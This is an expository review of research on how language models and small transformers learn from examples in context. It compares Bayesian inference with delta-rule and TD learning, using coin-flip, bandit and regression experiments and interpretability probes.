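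The martingale property follows from exchangeability, meaning that the probability of a sequence doesn't depend on the order of its outcomes. Falck and colleagues use de Finetti's theorem to show that a predictor of independent draws from a fixed source is Bayesian exactly when its sequences are exchangeable. A learner that violates the martingale property therefore cannot be Bayesian in this sense.

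In the main experiment, the prompt held 50 outcomes from a source with a win rate of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The language model then generated 25 or 100 more outcomes, one at a time, and the researchers repeated this many times. One check compared the average outcome early and late in these sequences, and another compared the correlations between outcomes at different distances. The researchers set the acceptable range by running an exact Bayesian model with a uniform prior through the same procedure.

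The models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. With 25 generated outcomes, most models stayed within the range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more frequent with 100. On normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on a task that described symptoms and disease in words. On the win-or-lose task, the larger GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may explain this order.

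Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. This holds if "Bayesian" means exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data, but the failures on long sequences may come from occasional lapses. They point out that if a model lapses with a small probability at each step, lapses accumulate. At 1% per step, the chance of at least one lapse is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100.

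The test also depends on what the learner assumes about the source. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) stresses that exchangeability is an assumption about how the data arise, not about the network. In the earlier task where a good and a bad machine swapped places with probability 0.1, the Bayesian learner's prediction levelled off at 0.72 after a run of wins, but its prediction for the pull after next was only 0.68, because the machines might swap in between. This learner is exactly Bayesian for that task but still fails the martingale test. A language model whose training text came from many changing sources could fail for the same reason.

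Passing the test does not single out Bayesian learning either. Consider a delta rule that generates outcomes from its own value $V$ and learns from them with separate rates for wins and losses. Its average value after one step is

$$E[V'] = V + (\alpha^+ - \alpha^-)\,V(1-V)$$

If the two rates are equal, the second term is zero and the delta rule satisfies the martingale property, even though its predictions depend on the order of the outcomes. With Claude's fitted rates of 0.87 and 0.10, a prediction of 0.5 would rise on average to 0.69 after one self-generated outcome. The test could therefore help settle the question from the previous section. If a language model's optimism is real and affects its predictions, they should drift upwards by a large amount, but they need not if the optimism is an artefact of the fit. None of the studies described here applied both methods to the same model.

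Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary question answering. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one sequence, and read the probability of each option directly from the model. The average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the sequence began with five answers the model had given independently. Kim and colleagues note that settled averages are necessary for the martingale property but do not prove it.

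A more direct test is to shuffle the examples in a prompt. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that shuffling can change a model's predictions and that this rules out an exact match with a posterior predictive. It makes the weaker claim that the models are Bayesian on average over orderings. Training can also make a model less sensitive to order. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. On a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects, 50 random reorderings of the earlier trials barely changed the models' predictions.

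### Coin flips

With coin flips, a researcher who chooses a prior can compare a model's predictions with an exact posterior. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, first measured what several open-weight models predicted before any evidence. Across 50 phrasings of the prompt, every model favoured heads, and the versions without instruction tuning typically gave it a probability of 60% to 80%. Telling these versions how biased the coin was hardly changed their predictions. Showing them flips worked better. Three examples helped considerably, but even 100 did not make the predictions fully match the coin's bias.

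Gupta and colleagues showed each model 100 flips to see how its predictions changed. The first 50 came from a coin that landed heads 75% of the time, and the rest from a coin that landed heads 25% of the time. The researchers compared the predictions with those of a Bayesian learner that keeps counts of heads and tails, $a$ and $b$, and multiplies both by a factor $\gamma$ before adding each new flip. With $\gamma = 1$, this is the ordinary Bayesian learner, while a smaller $\gamma$ gives older flips less weight.

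This learner is also a delta rule. Write $m = a/(a+b)$ for its estimate, $S = a+b$ for its total count, and $r$ for the new flip, with heads as 1. The update is then

$$m' = m + \frac{1}{\gamma S + 1}\,(r - m)$$

When $\gamma$ is below 1, $S$ settles at $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the learning rate settles at $1-\gamma$. The table gives the published values of $\gamma$ and the learning rates they imply.

| Model | Fitted $\gamma$ | Implied learning rate |
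|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 0.09 |

A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior would have a learning rate of about 0.02 after 50 flips. Gupta and colleagues describe the models as making local Bayesian updates with a slight discount, but a rate of 0.67 means that the latest flip counts for twice as much as all the earlier ones together. They say that they do not claim the models are Bayesian. They also report that instruction tuning generally lowers $\gamma$, which is true of two of the three pairs in the table but not of Mistral.

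This comes closest to a direct comparison of the two accounts on a language model, because a single parameter moves the fitted learner from one to the other. All eight fits fell on the delta-rule side. But the coin changed halfway through, and a Bayesian learner that allowed for such changes would also discount old flips, especially after the switch. The result therefore counts against a learner that assumes a fixed coin.

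*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, seven instruction-tuned ones from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model saw 100 flips of a coin that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and was asked after each flip to predict the next one. The study compared the model's probability of "heads" with the Bayesian prediction under a uniform prior. All the models' predictions moved in the right direction, but those of the smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, and those of the larger models often went too far towards 0 or 1.

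The overshoot may come partly from what the question asks for. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best single guess is always heads, so a model that has learned to give the best answer should put nearly all its probability on heads, even if its internal estimate of the coin is accurate. In a separate task, the models had to work out which of four types of user was rating films and then predict that user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. In a bandit task, too, a model's choices might not reflect its estimates accurately, and a fit to those choices can't measure the estimates separately.

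### Models that write out the calculation

The models in these tests answered directly. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) compared models from different release years with and without step-by-step reasoning and the ability to run code. One of their tests checks whether a model's stated probabilities are consistent with each other. For example, if exactly one of A and B must happen and a model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, someone who sells the model a bet on each at those prices collects 1.10 and pays out 1.00 whichever happens.

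Filbry and colleagues built an artificial laboratory, ProteinWorld, in which a model classifies invented proteins from the results of experiments. Each run uses new names and probabilities, and every model has the same prior as the exact Bayesian reference. Without reasoning, models generally violated Bayes' rule. They report that modern reasoning models calculate these posteriors exactly and stay consistent over more than ten observations. With code, they found, these models can also approximate posteriors that have no exact formula.

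This is strong evidence that current systems can do Bayesian inference when they have a stated prior and room to calculate. But it doesn't support the training argument, because a model can apply Bayes' rule as it would any other formula it learned from textbooks. Telling a model to be Bayesian is also not enough. In a courtroom persuasion task, *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that large models' beliefs correlated moderately with approximate Bayesian posteriors, and that the deviations persisted when the prompt asked for Bayesian updating. In strategic games, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' belief updates became less correlated with the Bayesian ones as play went on. A Bayesian learner's updates may shrink with experience, but their correlation with the correct updates would not fall.

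### Learning rates fitted to language models

Researchers who fit learning-rate models to language models have mostly prevented written calculation by asking for a choice with no explanation, as psychologists ask people for a button press. In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) gave models eight slot machines in four fixed pairs. Average payoffs ran from \$15 to \$36 in steps of \$3, so the better machine in the lowest pair averaged \$18 and the worse machine in the next pair averaged \$21. After 20 rounds in which they saw the payoffs of both machines in a pair, the models chose between all 28 possible pairings without feedback.

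GPT-4 Turbo tended to choose the \$18 machine over the \$21 one, as if it had learned that the first was the better of its pair. Stating the difference between the two payoffs in each round strengthened this bias in both GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70B. Instructing the models to estimate the expected winnings before choosing removed it. The prompt contained the same payoffs in every case, so the bias reflects how a model uses them under particular instructions, not a fixed limit on what it can learn from them.

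The follow-up, *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, by Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), covered five bandit tasks and four models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama-2-70B and Mixtral, for 1,200 runs in all. The researchers fitted delta rules in which the reward itself could be relative:

$$v = (1-\omega)\,x^{\text{abs}} + \omega\,x^{\text{rel}}$$

Here $x^{\text{abs}}$ is the payoff's position in the range of all payoffs so far, and $x^{\text{rel}}$ is its position in the range of the current round. In a pair, $x^{\text{rel}}$ is 1 for the higher payoff and 0 for the lower. The average fitted $\omega$ was 0.13 with plain prompts and 0.26 with prompts that stated the differences. If every machine in the \$15 to \$36 task paid exactly its average, a weight of 0.13 would give the \$18 and \$21 machines values of about 0.25 each. A weight of 0.26 would give the \$18 machine 0.37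 and the \$21 machine 0.21.

With plain prompts, the average learning rate was 0.48 for outcomes that confirmed the model's choice and 0.17 for outcomes that contradicted it. The inverse temperature averaged 20 in the learning phase, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. Claude showed the same kind of asymmetry, but here there is a particular reason to doubt that it reflects a confirmation bias. The example prompt in the first study lists what both machines paid in each round and does not mark which one the model chose. The follow-up also describes its plain prompt as a neutral list of both outcomes. If that list left out the choices too, the model had no record of them, since it keeps no memory between prompts. It could favour evidence for its earlier choices only by inferring those choices from the payoffs. Godara's artefact can arise without this inference, because a player that simply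 averages the listed payoffs can produce it.

Relative coding is harder to explain as an artefact of the fit, since it appears in the choices themselves. It also appeared in Gemma-7B, which had no instruction tuning, though the evidence is mixed. Gemma picked the machine with the better record within its pair 61% of the time with plain prompts, close to an ideal player's 62.5%, and 91% of the time when the prompts stated the differences. This is consistent with the idea that a text predictor follows whatever the text emphasises.

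*Rigidity in LLM Bandits* tested newer models, DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5, on a choice between planets X and Y that might hold gold. Each condition had 200 runs of 100 choices, and the model could output only one token per choice. When both planets had gold 25% of the time and the sampling settings were strict, the model chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in at least 90% of runs. Models almost always tried X first and rarely switched planets after a loss (3% of the time for DeepSeek and Gemini, 9% for GPT-4.1).

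A Bayesian player with a uniform prior would choose differently from the models. If X wins once and then loses twice, its estimated rate is 0.4, so an untried Y, estimated at 0.5, offers both a higher expected reward and more information. The models' choices would make sense under a prior in which gold is very rare, but that prior is a guess made after seeing the choices. In the unequal condition, X was always the better planet and the models tended to start with X, so their success there is hard to interpret.

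*Rigidity in LLM Bandits* explains the behaviour with a single fitted model, a delta rule with one learning rate and a softmax. The group learning rates were 0.09 to 0.22 when the planets were equal and 0.17 to 0.33 when they were not. The inverse temperature was capped at 5, and its estimate was almost exactly 5 in all but one condition. The paper first calls this genuine determinism, but later acknowledges that it may indicate a misspecified model.

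Misspecification seems the likelier explanation. The study scored each choice as 1 or 0, and values started at zero. The value of a planet that gives a reward 25% of the time therefore settles near 0.25. With an inverse temperature of 5, a player who has never tried the other planet would then leave about 22% of the time. To leave only 3% of the time, the player would need a gap of 0.70 between the values. The fitted model would switch far more often than DeepSeek or Gemini did. Adding a term for perseveration, which the paper suggests for future work, or raising the ceiling on the inverse temperature could change the learning rates as well as the fit.

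Neither these fits nor the study of Claude included a Bayesian learner for comparison. Hayes and colleagues fitted eight models in their larger study, all delta rules, and only one model in the planet study.

### How much training lets anyone assume

For a network trained only on bandits, it is reasonable to start by assuming that training made it Bayes-optimal within its training distribution, and a researcher can check this against an exact or near-exact reference. The argument supports a much weaker claim about a pretrained language model. Pretraining rewards working out what kind of source produced a sequence, so the model's predictions should move in the direction of the evidence, and the coin-flip studies found that they do. The argument doesn't establish how far each prediction moves, how the order of the evidence affects it, or how the model turns predictions into choices. The tests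 found large departures from Bayes-optimal updating in both the size of the moves and their dependence on order.

Finding the same fitted asymmetry in a language model as in a meta-trained transformer therefore doesn't show that the language model is rational. A better comparison would fit the Bayesian learner's prior and forgetting factor to the choices, as Gupta and colleagues did for the forgetting factor, and give every candidate model the same softmax and habit term. Even if the Bayesian learner then fit best, that would show only that the choices are consistent with some prior, not that training made them optimal.

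## What a good fit says about the computation inside a transformer

Suppose a delta rule fit a transformer's choices better than every sensible rival, including a Bayesian learner with the same softmax and habit term. That would be good evidence about the function the network computes, which maps past results to choices. We still wouldn't know which algorithm the network runs, because a network can produce exactly the delta rule's values without updating a value or computing a prediction error.

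### The delta rule as an attention pattern

Zhu and colleagues unrolled the delta rule for a machine that starts at zero. For any starting value $V_0$, the same algebra gives

$$V_n = (1-\alpha)^n\, V_0 + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{n} (1-\alpha)^{\,n-t}\, r_t$$

With a starting value of 0.5, a learning rate of 0.5 and rewards of 1, 0 and 1, updating after each pull gives 0.75, then 0.375, then 0.6875. The formula gives the same final value in one step. It weights the starting value and the first reward by 1/8 each, the second reward by 1/4 and the last by 1/2, so the sum is 0.0625 + 0.125 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.6875.

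A transformer is well suited to the one-step calculation. Its input contains all the earlier results, and attention computes weighted averages over earlier positions. To get the weights, attention gives each position a score, takes the exponential and divides by the total. If the score falls by about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) with each step back, the weights halve at each step. In the example, the rewards have raw weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4 from newest to oldest, and a fixed entry for the starting value can supply another 1/4. Dividing by the total, 2, gives exactly the delta rule's weights.

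If the scores do not fall, every result counts equally. Adding two imaginary results, one win and one loss, then makes the average 3/5, which is the Bayesian estimate under a uniform prior. So the same attention operation can produce either a Bayesian estimate or a delta-rule value, depending on how steeply its scores fall. This steepness has the same effect as the forgetting factor that Gupta and colleagues fitted to predictions of coin flips.

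In a bandit, the scores also have to screen out the other machine's results. To match the usual delta rule, the weights must shrink with each pull of the same machine, but a simpler pattern would shrink them with each line of the prompt. Suppose they shrink by 27% per line. A machine that the player pulls on every trial then has an effective learning rate of 0.27, but after a break of ten trials the newest result gets about 90% of the weight. The Kalman filter in the earlier example also raised its rate after such a break, to 0.58. A network with this pattern would behave a little like a learner that allows for drift, although it keeps no estimate of its uncertainty.

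### Four candidate algorithms

A recurrent network has to carry a summary of the past in its memory. Mikulik and colleagues could compare that summary with one set of counts in their simulation test. In a transformer, the information is spread over all the positions in the input.

A transformer could still keep a running value by storing the value so far at the position of each result, but its depth limits the number of successive updates. Each layer processes all positions at once, using the previous layer's output, so the value after the tenth pull must be computed in a later layer than the value after the ninth, and so on back to the first pull. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, likewise estimate that $n$ steps of an iterative algorithm take $n$ times as many layers as one step. A transformer with eight layers therefore cannot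 run 24 updates one after another in this way, however well a delta rule fits its choices over 24 pulls. It could, however, compute the weighted average in a single layer.

The table compares four algorithms a transformer might use to estimate a machine's payout. All start with an estimate of 0.5, and those with a learning rate use a rate of 0.5.

| Algorithm | Method | After 1, 0, 1 | After 1, 1, 0 | Prediction errors inside |
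|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | Total the wins and pulls, then divide | 0.60 | 0.60 | None |
| Running value | Correct a stored value after each result | 0.69 | 0.44 | One per result |
| Weighted average | Average all results, with more weight on recent ones | 0.69 | 0.44 | None |
| Layer-by-layer optimisation | Improve one guess in each of three layers, using all results each time | 0.65 | 0.65 | One per result in every layer |

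In the last row, each layer moves the guess halfway to the average of the results, 0.667. The guess goes from 0.5 to 0.583, 0.625 and 0.646.

Choices can distinguish some of these algorithms. If a player's estimate depends on the order of the results, the player is not using plain counts. But the running value and the weighted average always give the same estimate, so a constant-rate delta rule fits both perfectly, although only the running value uses prediction errors. The delta rule cannot exactly match layer-by-layer optimisation, even though that algorithm works almost entirely through prediction errors.

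An experiment on the network's internal activity could show whether it keeps a running value or computes a weighted average. After the rewards 1, 0, 1, a researcher changes only what the last position reads from the first reward's position, so that the first reward appears as 0. If the network computes a weighted average at the last position, its estimate falls by that reward's weight, from 0.6875 to 0.5625. If the last position only reads the latest stored value, the estimate doesn't change.

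### Prediction errors that run through the layers

Researchers have found layer-by-layer optimisation in trained transformers. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks that received a record of states and rewards and had to estimate the long-run value of one state. The networks made no choices. They used linear attention, which leaves out the exponentials and is easier to analyse. The researchers proved that, with suitable weights, layer $l$ performs this update:

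$$w_{l+1} = w_l + \frac{1}{n}\, C_l \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} \big(R_{j+1} + \gamma\, w_l^\top \phi_{j+1} - w_l^\top \phi_j\big)\, \phi_j$$

Here $\phi_j$ is a list of numbers describing the state at step $j$, $w_l$ is the current estimate of how those numbers translate into value, and $C_l$ sets the size of the update. The expression in brackets is the TD error. Every layer recomputes it for all $n$ steps in the record, so learning proceeds from layer to layer rather than over time.

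These errors differ from those of a trial-by-trial rule. In the example with rewards 1, 0, 1, the delta rule's estimate is 0.375 before the last reward, so its error is 0.625. In layer-by-layer optimisation, the errors for the same reward are 0.5, 0.417 and 0.375 in the three layers.

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training finds them. Wang, Blaser and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on 4,000 randomly generated tasks, with a TD loss that rewarded only good value estimates. The learned weights, averaged over 30 runs, closely matched the ones in the proof up to a scaling factor. The match is notable because the same architecture can also run other algorithms, such as the residual gradient method, which uses the same errors in a slightly different update. The match did not appear when the transition probabilities or the state descriptions were the same in every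 task.

In the one-layer case, a label such as "TD" may mean little. The guess starts at zero, so both predicted values in the TD error are zero, and the update reduces to a sum of rewards, each multiplied by a state description. Two sets of weights do this, and training settled on the one that leaves out the next state. Such a network takes the first step of TD learning, which is also the first step of an ordinary delta rule applied to the whole record.

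### The dispute over regression

A similar argument about transformers began with linear regression. Each example pairs an input $x$ with an output $y = w^\top x$, and the network has to infer the weights $w$ from the examples in its input. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, proposed that the network runs gradient descent on an implicit model as it processes the examples. One step of gradient descent from $w = 0$, with step size $\eta$, gives the prediction

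$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i\, (x_i^\top x)$$

A linear attention layer can compute the prediction that linear regression gives after one step of gradient descent from zero weights. It weights each earlier output by how similar its input is to the new one. Von Oswald and colleagues found that training produced weights matching this construction, but cautioned that it "may be one of many possible methods" behind in-context learning.

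Akyürek and colleagues compared the predictions of trained transformers with those of several textbook algorithms, on problems with eight weights and up to 40 examples. One of the algorithms, one-pass stochastic gradient descent, corrects its weights after each example in proportion to the error. If the input is always 1, this is the delta rule. The transformers' predictions matched this algorithm clearly less well than they matched ordinary least squares, which finds the weights that best fit all the examples together.

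With noise added to the outputs, the transformer's predictions most closely matched ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalises large weights. At every noise level, the best-fitting penalty was the noise variance divided by the prior variance, which makes ridge regression the Bayesian prediction. With a single weight and an input of 1, ridge regression with this penalty is the falling-rate delta rule from the insect example.

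The best-matching algorithm also changed with the network's depth. The closest match was a single step of gradient descent for one-layer networks, ridge regression for networks with two to four layers, and ordinary least squares for networks with eight or more. Akyürek and colleagues say the one-layer match was poor in absolute terms, so gradient descent was only the best of the algorithms tried.

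The algorithms in this dispute sometimes make the same predictions. Gradient descent from zero reaches the least-squares solution if it runs long enough on noiseless examples. *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context* (2023) shows that a version of gradient descent converges to the Bayes-optimal predictor when the attention operation suits the distribution of the data. A network can therefore run gradient descent internally and still make Bayesian predictions.

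Akyürek and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to recover particular quantities from the transformer's activity. The probes could recover the sum of each output times its input at around layer 7, and the least-squares weights at around layer 12. This order is consistent with an algorithm that computes the sum first, then uses it to compute the weights. But gradient descent, ridge regression and least squares all need that sum, so the probes can't distinguish between them. Akyürek and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

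Later papers weakened the link between layers and steps. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) studies optimisation procedures that a network learns to run internally. It shows that early layers can transform the inputs so that a single later step gives the least-squares solution, in which case the number of layers does not indicate the number of steps. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer network learns one step of gradient descent under a particular condition on its training data, but does not perform ordinary gradient descent in general. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an overview of deep learning theory, adds that a network may learn to rescale its steps to suit the inputs that were typical in training, which can be harmful on inputs with a different structure.

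All these networks were trained on regression problems or similar sequences. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that such results show what some transformer weights can do, but not that models pretrained on text do the same. They gave LLaMa-7B eight examples of news classification in ten different orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied. The probabilities changed with the order, whereas gradient descent gives the same result in any order because it averages the error over all the examples.

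This result rules out an exact match with gradient descent on the whole batch or with a Bayesian learner that ignores order. It is not evidence against a delta rule, which depends on order. Shen and colleagues also point out that von Oswald and colleagues' construction needs key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, and that LLaMa's matrices are much less sparse. This is weaker evidence, because a network can express the same calculation in rotated coordinates, where few entries are zero.

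### Narrowing down the possibilities

Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, connect the Bayesian account with the layer-by-layer one. In their theory, each layer pools a small amount of information from all the examples in the prompt, and what it pools can depend on the results of earlier layers, much as each question in a game of twenty questions can depend on the earlier answers. To isolate the benefit of depth, they gave deep and shallow networks the same total amount of pooled information, so a deep network could gain only by adapting what its later layers pool to the results of earlier ones.

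Whether extra layers help depends on the prior. If the regression weights follow a normal distribution, each question removes the same amount of uncertainty whatever the answer is, so the best questions can all be chosen in advance. With this prior, one-layer and multi-layer networks had about the same error. Raj and Reddy also built a prior shaped like a branching tree, in which each branch determines which weights matter next. With that prior, the multi-layer networks did better than the best strategy they could find that fixed its questions in advance, but worse than a simple strategy that chose each question using the earlier answers.

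They then tested the mechanism directly by recording the questions (the keys in the attention layers) that the network used for one prompt and inserting them while it processed another. If the network chooses its questions adaptively, the swap should do the most harm when the two prompts belong to distant parts of the tree and the swap happens in an early layer. The results matched this prediction. Swaps between nearby parts of the tree had no such effect, so general damage to the network does not explain the pattern.

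For a slot machine with a fixed payout rate and a uniform prior, the network needs only the total wins and pulls, whatever their values, so one round of pooling is enough. In tasks where extra layers help, the network's state after three layers is its belief after three rounds of pooling over the whole prompt, not after three trials, and a model fitted trial by trial has no variable that corresponds to it.

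### Error signals in Llama 3 70B

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for prediction errors inside Llama 3 70B, which Meta pretrained on text. In their main task, the model chose left or right to reach a state called apple or orange, then chose left or right again. It received points only after the second choice. In the basic version, a given pair of choices always led to the same state and earned the same number of points.

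The model played 100 games of 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven episodes. It often found the best route, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance. Demircan and colleagues fitted three models to the choices and scored them by negative log-likelihood, where lower is better:

| Fitted model | What drives its choices | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Points now and points expected later, learned from TD errors | 2,729 |
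| Myopic | Immediate points only, which makes it the ordinary delta rule | 2,864 |
| Repetition | How often the model chose the action in that state before | 5,745 |

The gap between Q-learning and the myopic model probably comes from the first choice, which is never rewarded, so the myopic model has no reason to prefer either side. Even Q-learning does not fit closely in absolute terms. If the fit covers the 4,600 choices that Llama made itself, random guessing would score about 3,188, and Q-learning gave each actual choice a typical probability of 0.55, against 0.54 for the myopic model. The repetition model was a weak comparison. It did worse than chance, which could not happen if the researchers had fitted its strength freely, because a strength of zero gives chance performance.

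The comparison omitted the most obvious alternatives. Since the payoffs are fixed, a player can find the highest number of points in the prompt and repeat that route. A Bayesian learner that knows the payoffs are fixed does much the same, because one visit reveals a route's exact value, making the effective learning rate 1. At the learning rate of 0.1 that Demircan and colleagues used, a plain delta rule starting from zero would value a 9-point route at 0.9 after one visit and at 3.7 after five. Both alternatives would choose quite differently from the delta rule in the early episodes, so comparing them with it could have been informative.

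Demircan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder for each of Llama's 80 blocks (layers). A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a model's internal activity from a limited number of active features, in the hope that each feature corresponds to something recognisable. One feature in block 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error of their Q-learning model. Like the TD error, it jumped when the payoffs or the routes changed halfway through a game.

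A correlation of 0.58 means that the two signals share about a third of their variance, and this was the best match among a few dozen active features in each of 80 blocks. The researchers also adjusted the Q-learning model to fit, averaging its error over the last four transitions because that number matched both the behaviour and the internal activity well. Many quantities rise and fall with a TD error, including the number of points just received and how unexpected they were. A learner that counts outcomes could also register that an outcome was unexpected.

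When Demircan and colleagues set the TD feature to zero before each choice, Llama earned less and Q-learning fitted its choices less well. Removing the feature that correlated least with the TD error did not worsen the fit. When they fixed the TD feature at a strongly negative value, features in later blocks correlated less with the Q-learning model's values and errors.

Llama's play depends on information that the feature carries, and that information resembles a prediction error. No behavioural fit could have shown this. It is still unclear what the network does with the information. If the feature partly encodes how good the last payoff was, removing it would also hurt a player that looks up the best route. A more specific test would be to raise the feature by a fixed amount after Llama chooses left. If Llama uses Q-learning, the value of left should then rise in proportion, the value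 of right should stay the same, and the change should fade gradually over later choices.

In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of 50 Q-learning agents in a 5-by-5 grid. It predicted them better when the prompt showed the correct rewards than when it showed random ones. Some features correlated at 0.75 or more with the agents' TD errors, and removing four of them made the predictions clearly worse. But because Q-learning agents had produced the text, a good predictor of it would need to track something close to the agents' values, whatever algorithm the predictor itself used.

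The third task had no rewards. Llama predicted the next stop of a random walk through a network of 15 points in three clusters, and this time the researchers also tested an alternative based on counting. Llama's features correlated more strongly with the successor representation (0.62), a table of how soon each point tends to follow another, than with counted transition probabilities (0.49). TD learning can build this table step by step, but a network could also compute it from the counts, because the table is a discounted sum of the transition probabilities over one step, two steps and so on. When the researchers removed the best-matching TD feature in block 64, accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9%, out of a maximum of 25%. The TD signal recovered quickly in later blocks, which suggests that the network can rebuild it from other information.

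Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that the alignment with Q-learning is imperfect and that they have not identified the circuits that compute the signals. They suggest that the fitted model include a tendency to repeat choices.

### A value signal without value learning

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, show how a network can appear to learn values when it does something else. They trained three-layer transformers on navigation tasks, also with a 5-by-5 grid. The network received a record of exploration in a new environment and had to output the best move from a given square. A probe accurately recovered a square's value from the network's activity, as expected of a learner that stores values. But the probe was more accurate when they defined value by straight-line distance to the goal than when they defined it by the available moves.

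Further tests supported a geometric explanation. By the second layer, the network's activity encoded the position of the current square and the direction of the goal. When Fang and Rajan blocked attention to records of the squares in between, the network still chose correctly, so it was not planning a path step by step at that point. They conclude that it works out the direction to the goal and moves that way.

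In tree-shaped mazes, the same training led to a different method. The network marked the stored records that lay on the route to the reward, and at decision time it checked whether the current position appeared in a marked record. If not, it went back towards the root, which is the right move from all but six of the 127 positions. The probe could recover values only within two or three steps of the reward, so these values could not guide the network from further away.

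This also applies to the grid task of Demircan and colleagues. When each step subtracts a point, the value of a square depends mostly on its distance from the goal, so a feature that tracks distance would also track value.

### Which inferences from a fit are valid

Evidence against an algorithm is easier to get than evidence for it. If a network's choices differ systematically from everything an algorithm and its choice rule could produce, the network is not running that combination, but if they agree, many other algorithms remain possible. The table applies this to the kinds of findings in the studies above.

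| Finding | Valid inference | Invalid inference |
|---|---|---|
| A delta rule predicts the choices better than serious rivals, and its own simulated play looks like the network's | Past results affect the choices roughly as they would under a delta rule, and the model should predict play in similar tasks | The network stores a value or computes prediction errors |
| No constant-rate delta rule can reproduce the choices | The network does not follow that rule with that choice model | The network has no prediction errors inside |
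| The fitted learning rate is higher when payouts change often | The network gives recent results more weight in those conditions | The network contains a learning rate that it adjusts |
| The fitted rate is higher for wins than for losses | A constant rate with no bias does not describe the choices | The network expects too much reward, since an unbiased learner can produce the same fit |
| A probe recovers a value or a count | The activity contains that information | The network uses it to choose |
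| Removing a feature that resembles a prediction error makes play worse | Play depends on something that the feature carries | The network updates values by a delta rule |
| Changing the activity shifts the estimate by the amount that one algorithm predicts and its rivals do not | The network probably uses that algorithm in this task | Other networks, or the same network in other tasks, use it too |

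The second row requires care with the choice rule. If a researcher samples a language model at temperature 0 and fits a softmax, the softmax may cause a poor fit even if the model's value estimates follow the delta rule. The models' rigid play on the two planets, for example, is not enough to reject delta-rule values.

Researchers can use a transformer's depth to rule out some algorithms without access to its activity. When a transformer answers without writing anything out, its number of layers limits how many updates it can perform in sequence. A small transformer with too few layers for the number of pulls of one machine can't be running a literal trial-by-trial rule. This argument doesn't rule out trial-by-trial learning in Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, because each game had only 60 choices, including 14 random ones that Llama didn't make.

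The last row of the table describes the strongest evidence. Raj and Reddy's swapped questions come closest to it, because their theory predicted which swaps would hurt and in which layers. Even that evidence applies only to the network and tasks tested. The transformers that learned TD on varied tasks did not learn it when part of the task stayed fixed, and Fang and Rajan's navigation networks used one method in grids and another in mazes.
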